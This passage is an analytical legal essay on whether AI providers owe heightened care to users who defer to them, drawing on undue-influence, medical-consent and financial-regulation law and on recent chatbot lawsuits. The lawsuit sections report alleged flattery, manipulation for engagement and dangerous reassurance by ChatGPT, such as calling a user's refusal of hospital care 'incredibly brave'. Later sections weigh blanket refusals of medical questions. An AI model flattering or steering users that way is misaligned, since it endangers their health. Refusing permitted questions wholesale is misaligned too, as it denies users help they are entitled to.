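B is in a better position than the lender or Lynn, who were businesses or businesspeople dealing at arm's length. The lender also had the right answer in its own files. B, a person with a sore back, had no such file, but could have read the leaflet in the warfarin box or asked a pharmacist for free. Whether B's reliance was reasonable depends on how natural it would have been to do either.

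### Trust that makes a transaction suspect

A court can cancel a gift or contract that someone made because of another person's improper influence, which the law calls "undue influence". Direct proof of it is often hard to find. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained that a court can infer undue influence if the person placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation, as when a client gives most of her savings to her financial adviser. The adviser then has to produce evidence that nothing improper happened.

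Lord Scott said that the strength of this presumption depends on the nature of the relationship and of the transaction. Lord Nicholls said that the more a transaction disadvantages the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation must be. Deep trust therefore makes a damaging transaction more suspect and increases the trusted person's burden of justifying it. In practice, the safest course for an adviser is to make sure that the client gets independent advice before giving the adviser anything.

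In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, judges presume influence, so the client or patient doesn't have to prove trust. But trust alone never makes a transaction suspect. Lord Nicholls thought people would rightly ridicule the law if a child's birthday present to a parent needed a defense. Mrs. Etridge herself lost because the trial judge found that her husband had not unduly influenced her.

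It is also not always enough that the person understood what she was doing. Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone can understand exactly what a large gift involves and still be making it under another's influence. This counts against the idea that an assistant can discharge its duty just by explaining things clearly. Clear explanations help C, who lacked information about warfarin and ibuprofen, but they do much less for a user who writes "I submit to your wisdom completely".

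Most of the appeals in *Etridge* came from wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The House of Lords required the banks to take some simple precautions, even though the banks themselves had not influenced anyone. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that these precautions do not vary with the risk. A bank must take them whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan will pay off the debts of only one of them. In that case, £39,500 of the £384,000 loan was for one partner's debts. The court thought that lenders could not judge how much risk a particular relationship involved.

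The law therefore applies a sliding scale to the trusted person and a fixed rule to an institution that sees only the paperwork. An AI provider influences the user through its product, as the trusted person does directly, but it usually knows as little about the user's state of mind as the institution does.

The precautions also have to give real protection. In one of the *Etridge* appeals, a clerk in a solicitor's office asked a wife, in front of her husband, whether he had explained the documents, and then witnessed her signature. Lord Hobhouse called this kind of procedure a charade. A box that users tick to confirm they know AI makes mistakes may give them just as little protection.

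### Why the two rules differ

Excessive trust in a solicitor can weaken one claim and strengthen another. The lender in *Steel* lost because it had trusted the solicitor too readily, but a client who hands her savings to her own solicitor without asking any questions has a better chance of recovering them because she asked none.

Part of the explanation is that the trusted person in an undue influence case has usually benefited at the other's expense, while a careless adviser normally gains nothing from the mistake. If exploiters could use a victim's excessive trust as a defense, winning more trust would make exploitation safer. When an adviser makes an honest error, the court has to decide who should bear the loss, and it can be fair to leave it with the person who relied on the advice if they could have avoided it by opening a file.

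The remedies also differ. When a court cancels a gift, the recipient returns what he should never have had. Damages for bad advice can far exceed what the adviser earned, and in *Caparo* Lord Bridge worried about liability to an unlimited number of people. Requiring reasonable reliance is one way to limit that liability.

It also matters whether the person could have been expected to check. A lender's employees can check whenever they like, but someone under another's influence may not feel free to, so their failure to ask questions is part of the evidence that something has gone wrong.

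Fraud is closer to undue influence in this respect. The Vermont Supreme Court contrasted Lynn's claim with an older fraud case, in which it had held that a deceiver can't excuse himself by saying the victim should have discovered the lie. It later limited this rule in situations that plainly call for an independent inquiry. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), a law review article, argues that American judges erred when they began to treat "justifiable" reliance in fraud cases as reasonable reliance. A fraudster can then escape liability by arguing that a reasonable person wouldn't have believed the lie, which leaves the most trusting people with the least protection.

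Both rules often favor the same person. A patient who trusts her doctor completely is usually relying on him reasonably, as one rule requires, and the other rule protects her if he persuades her to leave him her house. The rules give different results when people trust someone more than the relationship warrants.

The ibuprofen example fits the rule on bad advice better. Neither the assistant nor its provider gained anything from the wrong answer, so it is at least relevant that B could have asked a pharmacist. If the assistant had instead steered B toward an expensive supplement on which the provider earned a commission, B's readiness to believe the assistant would be a reason to scrutinize the recommendation, and the provider could hardly cite that readiness in its defense.

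### What a doctor has to tell a patient

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. In a vaginal delivery, there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, which is an emergency for both mother and child. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk and had a policy of not raising it, because she believed most diabetic women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

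Before 2015, British courts often judged what doctors should tell patients by what a responsible body of doctors would tell them. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk of a recommended treatment, and of the reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

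Here, the content of the duty varies. The court drew on an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), about a woman who was already blind in one eye when she had an operation that put the sight of the other at risk. Her situation resembled Paris's, except that she needed information rather than goggles. The court also said that percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that depends on what the risk would mean for the patient's life.

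The court found it backward to give more information to patients who asked for it, as an earlier approach had done, since the people who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it and most need to hear about it. It added that most patients feel somewhat intimidated by doctors. So a patient who defers and asks nothing is owed no less information. The same reasoning would help C, who asked about a sore back and never mentioned warfarin. The duty depends on circumstances that the doctor knows *or ought to know*, and a careful pharmacist would ask what else C was taking.

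But patients may also decide they would rather not hear about the risks, and a doctor need not force a discussion on someone who has made this clear. Deference therefore does reduce the duty when the patient has chosen it, as a patient who says "I'd rather leave it to you" may have done. A patient who says nothing may not know there is a choice to make.

The court also did not want doctors to respond to deference by taking over. It preferred to treat patients as adults who can accept responsibility for risks, and rejected the view that they place themselves in their doctors' hands. Doctors are supposed to have a conversation that leaves the patient able to decide, and the court said that neither a barrage of technical detail nor a routine signature on a consent form would achieve this. It considered the objection that consultations are too short for such conversations, and answered that the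 law should oblige even hurried doctors to pause for them.

### Sorting clients in advance

Courts look at reliance after something has gone wrong, while financial regulators have tried to decide beforehand who needs more protection. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, divide most investors into retail and professional clients. Retail clients get the fullest information and warnings. When a firm gives advice, it must find out about a retail client's knowledge and experience, but it can generally assume that a professional client has enough of both.

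A retail client can ask for professional status and give up some protection. Under the 2018 rules, the client must meet two of three conditions: an average of ten sizable trades per quarter over the past year, a portfolio of more than €500,000, or at least a year in a relevant financial job. The firm must also assess whether the client is capable of making these decisions and warn the client in writing which protections they will lose.

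These conditions measure experience and wealth, not how far a client defers. A rich former banker can therefore qualify as a professional even if he does whatever his adviser tells him, and a schoolteacher who reads every document remains a retail client. Regulators accept such mistakes because a firm can verify a portfolio's size much more easily than it can tell how far a client defers. The default also matters, because members of the public start with the higher level of protection and have to do something to lose it.

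The UK's Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority brought into force in July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms have to test whether customers understand important communications, consider the needs of vulnerable customers, and monitor whether some groups fare worse than others. Customers remain responsible for their own choices, and they can't sue a firm simply for breaching the duty.

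One standard applies to all retail customers, but a firm may have to do different things for different people to meet it. A bank that finds older customers misreading a letter has to fix the letter, even if everyone else understands it. An AI provider could use the same approach for deferential users without identifying any of them.

### Therapists, teachers and clergy

Some of the relationships in which people defer most involve little money and few contracts, and professional ethics sets many of the duties that courts set elsewhere.

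Psychotherapists have thought about deference for over a century. Sigmund Freud used the term "transference" for patients' tendency to direct toward the therapist feelings and expectations from earlier relationships, often with their parents. A patient may find her therapist uniquely wise within weeks, for reasons that may have little to do with the therapist's merits. Freud warned analysts not to attribute a patient's love to their own charms. The therapist must not exploit these feelings or take them at face value, and in some kinds of therapy examining them is part of the treatment.

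The American Psychological Association's ethics code has long prohibited psychologists from having sexual relationships with current clients, and with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, such relationships are acceptable only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist must show that there was no exploitation. This resembles the presumption in *Etridge*, except that no explanation can justify a relationship with a current client. The code also requires psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, even if the client wants to continue.

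Teachers have a similar responsibility not to exploit their students' trust, and in England and Wales part of it is criminal law. A teacher who has sex with a 17-year-old pupil commits an offense, even though the age of consent is 16. Parliament extended the rule to sports coaches and religious instructors in 2022. Good teachers also treat deference as temporary. A child learning long division has to take the method on trust, but if pupils still needed to ask about every step years later, their teacher would have failed them.

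The classic case for clergy is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). A young woman joined a religious sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and gave nearly everything she owned to the Mother Superior. The sisterhood's rules discouraged members from seeking outside advice. The Court of Appeal held that she could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she had asked sooner. The Mother Superior had not enriched herself or done anything plainly dishonest, but good intentions did not make it safe to accept a large gift from someone so obedient. As the House of Lords recalled in *Etridge*, one judge doubted that independent advice would have been enough without proof that she was free to follow it.

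But this doctrine mainly covers property and contracts. The woman could ask for her money back, but no court could have returned the years she had spent in the sisterhood. Courts have been even more reluctant to supervise spiritual advice. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. People may rely on a pastor as heavily as on a psychiatrist without the pastor owing them the same legal duty. Most people would still think the pastors should have looked for help, which suggests that the moral duty can go well beyond the legal one.

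### Mentors

Mentors usually have no license and no contract with the people they advise. Duties commonly attributed to them include giving honest feedback, keeping confidences, disclosing conflicts of interest, admitting the limits of their own experience, and not taking credit for a junior colleague's work. They should also try to make the junior colleague less dependent on them.

Deference affects several of these duties. Suppose an editor mentors a young reporter who treats everything he says as an instruction. If he wonders aloud whether her investigation is worth the trouble, she may drop it, whereas a more confident reporter would argue. So he has to be more careful with casual remarks to her. He should also help her differently, perhaps by asking how she would open the story before telling her how he would, explaining his reasons, and sending her to colleagues who disagree with him.

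Making more of her decisions instead would keep her safe from mistakes only while he was around. But if she is about to publish something libelous, he should simply tell her not to.

The duty to reduce dependence also depends on why someone wants advice. People don't hire accountants to learn accounting, and B wanted to know about ibuprofen without having to learn pharmacology, so a tutorial would be tiresome. The daughter deciding whether to move her mother into a care home is more like the young reporter, because she has to live with the decision and may face others like it. The same is true of a student who asks an assistant to plan every essay. If general-purpose assistants have a mentor's duty at all, they have it only toward some users, and sometimes only for some of a user's questions.

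A mentor usually gains some credit when a former junior does well alone. But an AI provider may lose revenue when a user stops needing its assistant, so it may not encourage independence unless it has another reason to.

### How far an assistant resembles a professional

Doctors must meet a minimum standard to get a license and can lose it if they fall below that standard, so patients can reasonably trust a doctor they have never met. A general-purpose assistant has no medical license, so B had less reason to rely on it, which would weaken a claim like the lender's in *Steel*. But the lack of a license doesn't show that a provider may take less care. If no medical board is checking the assistant's competence, somebody else has to, and the provider is best placed to do so. The duty in *Hedley Byrne* arose because a bank had special knowledge and knew that someone would act on what it said.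 It did not depend on a professional license.

An assistant's knowledge of the individual is a more important difference. The decisions in *Paris* and *Montgomery* depended on what the employer and the doctor knew, or should have known, about one person. A family doctor has a patient's records and can see that she looks frightened. An assistant may have only one sentence from a user, and Bean and colleagues found that people's first messages often left out facts needed for a correct answer. This limits what we can reasonably expect from an assistant, but it can ask questions. One that remembers months of conversations may also know more about a user than a doctor who sees her once a year, and ignorance becomes a less plausible excuse the more it remembers.

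Professionals can also choose their clients. A solicitor can turn down a case, and in *Hedley Byrne* Lord Devlin based the duty on a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". An assistant answers nearly anyone who types a question, but its provider chose to offer it to the public on those terms. The assistant also replies directly to the person who asked, and the conversation often shows exactly what the answer is for. In this respect it is closer to a bank answering a request for a reference than to the auditors in *Caparo*, whose report reached a bidder they had not been writing for. Whether this is enough for legal liability is a matter for the lawsuits over chatbots.

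Payment matters less than one might expect. The agency in *Hedley Byrne* paid the other side's bank nothing, and Lord Devlin described such relationships as equivalent to a contract in everything but payment. The American rule requires only that the supplier of the information have a financial interest in the transaction. Users who pay nothing may still bring an AI provider data, advertising income or future subscribers. How the provider earns its money matters more than whether a particular user pays. If it profits when users follow a recommendation, a recommendation they follow out of trust is as suspect as a client's gift to a solicitor.

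The number of people served is the hardest feature to compare. A family doctor may have two thousand patients, while a popular assistant may have hundreds of millions of users. This could make the provider's liability enormous, the kind of outcome that worried Lord Bridge. Caparo's lawyers answered a similar worry by arguing that a limited group can still be large. They lost, but their argument is a fair one for users who each put a question to the assistant themselves.

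Precautions also cost less per question when an assistant answers many of them. If a system for checking drug interactions cost $2 million, it would be an absurd expense for one doctor, but for an assistant that answered 100 million medical questions, it would come to two cents a question. The court in *Montgomery* considered the objection that doctors don't have time for a proper conversation. That objection has little force for an assistant, which can ask a few more questions at any hour without keeping another patient waiting.

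However, errors are harder to catch when many people rely on the same assistant. If one pharmacist wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, her customers may hear otherwise from another pharmacist. If a widely used assistant makes the same mistake, B's neighbor, sister and colleague may all get the same wrong answer from it, and B could ask each of them for a second opinion and become more confident in it.

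## Whether AI companies owe users a duty of this kind in law

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over medical advice that he says nearly killed him. No court has tested the allegations below, which come from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, dated July 2026.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had been ill for two years and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms, so he started asking ChatGPT about them too. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan, but didn't tell him to consult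 a provider. By March it was recommending doses of supplements.

His lawyers say that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer and disappeared once ChatGPT had won his trust. "Disappeared" seems too strong even by their own account, in which ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist and "a skilled provider" in June 2025. But it allegedly followed both remarks with reasons to think he could manage without one.

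That June, Winters had several dizzy spells, one during a sermon. Paramedics thought he was stable. He says ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13, blood clots in both lungs almost killed him, hours after ChatGPT allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous.

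Winters pointed out a contradiction in the advice about medication and repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was sure he didn't need a doctor. But he was asking ChatGPT to check its own answers, which gave him none of the protection user A got from a pharmacist.

The medical evidence on causation is open to argument. His doctors concluded the clots had formed because he moved so little, but they also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he may have been ill before ChatGPT encouraged him to rest, and his stronger complaint would be that its reassurance delayed the diagnosis.

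OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* also reports the company's view that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies them. That view has some merit, since other people had urged Winters to see a doctor. The first reply is weaker because OpenAI invites users to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health. It launched that product in January 2026, though, so the invitation matters more for later users than for Winters.

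### What his reliance contributes to the case

Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to "all foreseeable users", not that it owed him more care than others. They don't claim negligent misrepresentation or breach of fiduciary duty, where his reliance and trust would matter most. They use his reliance mainly to show that OpenAI could foresee the harm and that ChatGPT caused it.

| Claim | What Winters alleges about reliance |
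|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT's confident, human-like tone made reliance foreseeable, and reliance led to the injury |
| Failure to warn | Proper warnings would have prevented the reliance |
| Negligent design | OpenAI could foresee that people would turn to ChatGPT in a health crisis |
| Unlicensed medical practice | He relied on what seemed equivalent to licensed care |
| Unfair business practices | OpenAI misdescribed its safety features to make consumers rely on them |

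A separate claim against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concerns rushed safety testing and doesn't depend on reliance. If Winters had ignored ChatGPT and gone to hospital in June, most of his claims, like user A's, would fail for lack of an injury, but OpenAI would have had the same duty to design the product carefully.

The claim about unlicensed practice is based on two California statutes. Section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code forbids practicing medicine without a certificate, and Section 4999.9 forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed human professional is providing their advice. Under negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant who broke a statute was careless if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. If that presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken due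 care.

Section 4999.9 comes closest to a rule about perceived authority because it targets the impression an AI system creates. But it took effect in January 2026, almost six months after Winters's embolism. His lawyers also infer the prohibited impression from ChatGPT's clinical tone and its use of his medical history, and they quote no message in which it posed as a human doctor. Section 2052 was already in force, but the court would have to decide whether a company practices medicine when its software answers a patient's questions. If it does, the statute protects patients whether or not they trust the software.

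Other cases may depend on the same presumption. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of eight earlier suits against OpenAI also included claims of negligence per se.

Winters wants damages, a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe, and built-in refusals of questions about diagnosis and treatment. The refusals might have saved him, but they would apply to every user, including those with no doctor to ask.

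### Other lawsuits over advice

The Next Web repeats a report that Winters's suit is the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because two months earlier the mother of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had sued over what ChatGPT told him about drugs. She alleges that it recommended mixing Xanax and kratom on the day he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that she also accuses OpenAI of giving medical advice without a license. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Withdrawing that version protects later users, but the court still has to decide what OpenAI owed Nelson.

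CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit by David Rosenthal, who alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Someone who has already heard a professional's view will usually struggle to argue that he had to trust a chatbot. His argument is stronger if the chatbot's reassurance led him to discount that view.

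The suit that depends most directly on reliance is *Craddock v. OpenAI*, covered in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). Craddock, who owns a bridal design business, says that ChatGPT drafted inadequate confidentiality agreements for her to send to manufacturers. Unlike Winters, she alleges negligent misrepresentation, a claim that requires her reliance to have been reasonable.

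From midnight until 5 a.m. one night, Craddock questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness, asked it to be accurate in future, and had it "sign" contracts promising honesty and confidentiality. She now argues that those contracts bind OpenAI. A court may wonder why she accepted the chatbot's own assurance when she had such serious doubts about it. She responds that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a capable business assistant and made it communicate with human-like authority.

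The law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that the core issue in these cases is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. User B's exchange resembles both in part, since B asked about a fact that a library would hold, but the assistant gave a direct answer about what was safe.

State attorneys general also filed eight suits against OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the harms. A state enforcing consumer protection law often doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on a misleading claim, so a court could penalize OpenAI for inviting unmerited trust without examining how far each user deferred.

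### What courts have decided

The clearest finding of a duty comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about discounted fares after a grandmother's death, and it wrongly indicated that customers could claim the discount after traveling. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

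Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal still found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. This helps user B, who also could have found the right answer elsewhere. But Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer, which makes duty and reliance easier to establish than they would be for a general-purpose assistant answering a question about drugs. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

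In the United States, the most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision, emphasizes in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the court accepted that AI systems can be products. At that stage, however, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the company had breached a duty.

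Treating a chatbot as a product may help some deferential users more than others. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. Winters can base his claim on design, since he blames ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and its tendency to prolong conversations. B's complaint is about one wrong sentence, so to fit the same rule B would have to argue that the sentence resulted from a design defect, such as the lack of a check against a drug database.

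Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. Without that immunity, a lawsuit can continue, but the person suing still has to establish that the company owed them a duty.

Most of the other rulings so far are procedural. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI in February. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the judge also paused them until a trial judge could take over. In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate wrongful death suit, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows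 that the dispute was about overlap with the state cases.

In a very different case, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be harder to use against Winters, who was the person at risk and says he described his symptoms to ChatGPT for weeks.

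### Should AI companies be fiduciaries?

Some legal scholars want a duty of loyalty as well as a duty of care. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". Like a lawyer's clients, their users have to share a great deal of personal information, can't see what happens to it, and depend on the company not to misuse it. Balkin would therefore require these companies to handle the information with care, keep confidences, and not use what they know to betray or manipulate people. He wouldn't require a social network to look after its users' health as a doctor would.

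A duty based on personal information might help Winters, who uploaded medical records and alleges that ChatGPT stored details of his faith and used them to keep him engaged. It would do little for B, who deferred completely to the assistant but told it almost nothing.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company earns more by keeping people online, loyalty to users would require directors to give up some of that profit. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, and that a duty to users would be part of that law.

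His reply addresses the formal conflict, since a company that owns hospitals can pay dividends even though its doctors must put patients first. It is less effective against Khan and Pozen's further concern that a vague duty would leave a harmful business model intact and draw attention away from stronger regulation. A company with a financial reason to read its duty narrowly will probably do so until a court stops it.

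The conflict is stronger at some companies than at others. A company that sells subscriptions can profit from a user who gets a good answer and logs off, whereas one that sells advertising loses attention it could have sold. OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects. That gives the directors more freedom to put users first, but it doesn't give users a right to sue if the directors choose not to.

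In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) bases the duty on how the assistant behaves. On this view, a company that designs an assistant to act like a human adviser, and so signals understanding, attentiveness or competence, takes on an adviser's responsibilities. A fiduciary assistant would have to act in the user's interests, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to say so to a user who asked about small-business loans.

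Erickson argues that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy an assistant. As a legal matter, this is enough to answer the objection that an assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson also replies that a hammer doesn't give personalized guidance on every part of someone's life or imitate a relationship. That difference is a reason assistants might need stricter rules than hammers, but it also limits the proposal. B treated the assistant as a handy reference book, and if its designers had made it as impersonal as one, B's deference would not make them fiduciaries.

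Another objection is that a loyal assistant would be overbearing. It might refuse to compare vapes, for instance, because vaping is bad for the user. Erickson wants the assistant to act as an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn the user about the risks and still answer. It might refuse in more extreme cases, depending on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it would affect other people. These factors are sensible, but Erickson doesn't say how to weigh them, and a company facing lawsuits might have its assistant refuse when in doubt.

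Erickson answers doubts about feasibility by pointing out that law firms and doctors' offices manage to operate under fiduciary duties. But lawyers and doctors usually know their clients. An AI company could work out Winters's "best interest" more easily than B's, because it has months of stored conversations with Winters.

A duty of loyalty also addresses a particular kind of wrong, in which a company puts its own interests ahead of the user's. If ChatGPT's design put Winters's engagement ahead of his health, as he alleges, OpenAI was disloyal to him. Erickson accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. The wrong answer about ibuprofen benefited nobody, so B's complaint would be about care, and B could make it without calling the company a fiduciary.

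### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that companies that provide language models should have a general duty of truthfulness, which wouldn't depend on a relationship with the user. They found that European law imposes such duties only in limited settings. Their proposal addresses what they call "careless speech", meaning answers that sound authoritative but are inaccurate, incomplete or fail to indicate uncertainty. Each error may be too small to sue over, but together they can damage education, science and public knowledge.

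A duty to tell the truth would treat A and B identically. A has no claim in negligence, but under this duty the provider could be at fault for giving A the answer. Users' deference helps explain why the duty is needed, but the provider owes the same duty however much a particular user defers.

The duty would be hardest to apply where people disagree about the truth. No regulator could mark an answer to the daughter's question about the care home as correct. C's case is difficult because the answer was true, and incomplete only in light of a fact C hadn't mentioned. The duty would protect C only if it required the assistant to ask about such facts, or at least to mention the common exceptions.

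### Proposals for a duty of care in legislation

Much of the campaign for a statutory duty of care concerns children. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors", evaluate their products for child safety, and publish the results. The proposed duty depends on the user's age and on whether the company could foresee the harm, so it would protect a teenager who doubted everything the chatbot said but not B or Winters, who are adults.

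Age is simpler to write into a law than deference, and many people who would oppose restrictions for adults accept them for children. But the group blames some of the harm on chatbots' memory of past conversations and their human-like personalities, which it says exploit the vulnerabilities of young users. Winters, who is in his fifties, also blames both features. If he is right about what happened to him, a law limited to minors would not protect some of the people those features harm.

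Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let people of any age sue AI developers under federal product liability law, including for unreasonably careless design and inadequate warnings. This approach is closer to ordinary negligence, so a developer's duty would not have to depend on users' reliance, but foreseeable reliance could affect which precautions were reasonable.

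A New York bill, S7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that a person could not lawfully give without a professional license. The owner could not avoid liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. B could sue under such a law if the answer about ibuprofen counted as medical practice, without first proving a special relationship with the company. But the safest way for a company to comply might be to stop answering medical questions, including those its chatbot answers well.

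## One standard for all users, or more care for those who defer more

A law like the New York bill would give users who check an AI's answers the same protection as users who don't. If deference matters morally, this approach seems blunt. A provider could instead adjust its care to the individual user, or to the subject, taking more care with questions about health, money and law. Or it could keep a single standard, set at the level the most deferential users need.

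### Fitting care to the person

Precautions have drawbacks, and people differ in which ones they need. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) argue that courts should tailor the standard of care to each injurer's tendency to create risks and ability to reduce them. Applied to AI, this would require more care from the most capable providers, but for all their users. Ben-Shahar's *Personalized Law*, a talk on the two law professors' later book, extends the idea to the people whom the law protects, so that vulnerable consumers would get stronger protections. By the same logic, B could be entitled to stronger protections than A.

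*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) provides the best evidence that fitting an assistant to each user can help. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant did 30 problems, learning the correct answer after each one and then rating their trust in the AI out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower.

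Some participants saw reasons why the AI's advice might be wrong whenever their trust rose above 8. This cut their acceptance of wrong advice at those moments by 10–23%. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one version of the science task it left trusting participants worse off than if they had seen none. Making trusting participants wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced their over-reliance.

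Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the researchers knew how much participants trusted the AI only because they asked them after every problem. So tailoring the assistant to each user can work when the provider knows who is too trusting, but few users would put up with a trust survey after every answer.

### Fitting care to the subject

A provider can usually tell the subject from the question. It can see that a question about warfarin is medical, and check the answer against a drug database, without knowing anything about the user. Mistakes about health, money and law can do serious harm, and a provider can take extra care in these fields without treating any particular user as gullible.

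However, people most often hand over their judgment outside the fields with licensed professionals. In Anthropic's summary of the Claude.ai study, about 3% of conversations on law and government had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 1.2% of those on business and finance. The rate for relationships, which a list of "health, money and law" leaves out, was much higher. Money still belongs on the list because about a quarter of all conversations touched on business and finance, so a rate of 1.2% comes to roughly 3,000 of every million conversations.

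Subjects are also broad. "How many bones are in the hand?" is a medical question, but a wrong answer would rarely hurt anyone. The daughter's question about the care home involves health, money, law and family. A provider would do better to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do, and use the subject as a first clue.

### One standard for everyone

The case for a single standard is that A and B send the same words, so a provider that waited for signs of deference would have given B no extra protection. For a similar reason, the UK Supreme Court chose a fixed rule for banks, which can't judge how much influence one partner has over another.

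How much a single high standard burdens other users depends on the precaution. They lose nothing when the provider makes answers more accurate, apart from a share of the expense, but warnings and pauses can interrupt them unnecessarily. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that users may find added context irrelevant or pedantic, and raises the question of how much mental "friction" is best for each person. If every answer came with the warnings that the most deferential user needs, many people would stop reading them, perhaps including that user. A single high standard therefore makes more sense for the content of answers than for interruptions.

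### Looking for signs of deference

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance within a single session. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used it to solve quizzes, summarize an article and plan a trip. People who let more of the errors into their work tended to skip the instructions, paste in whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. Those who caught more errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

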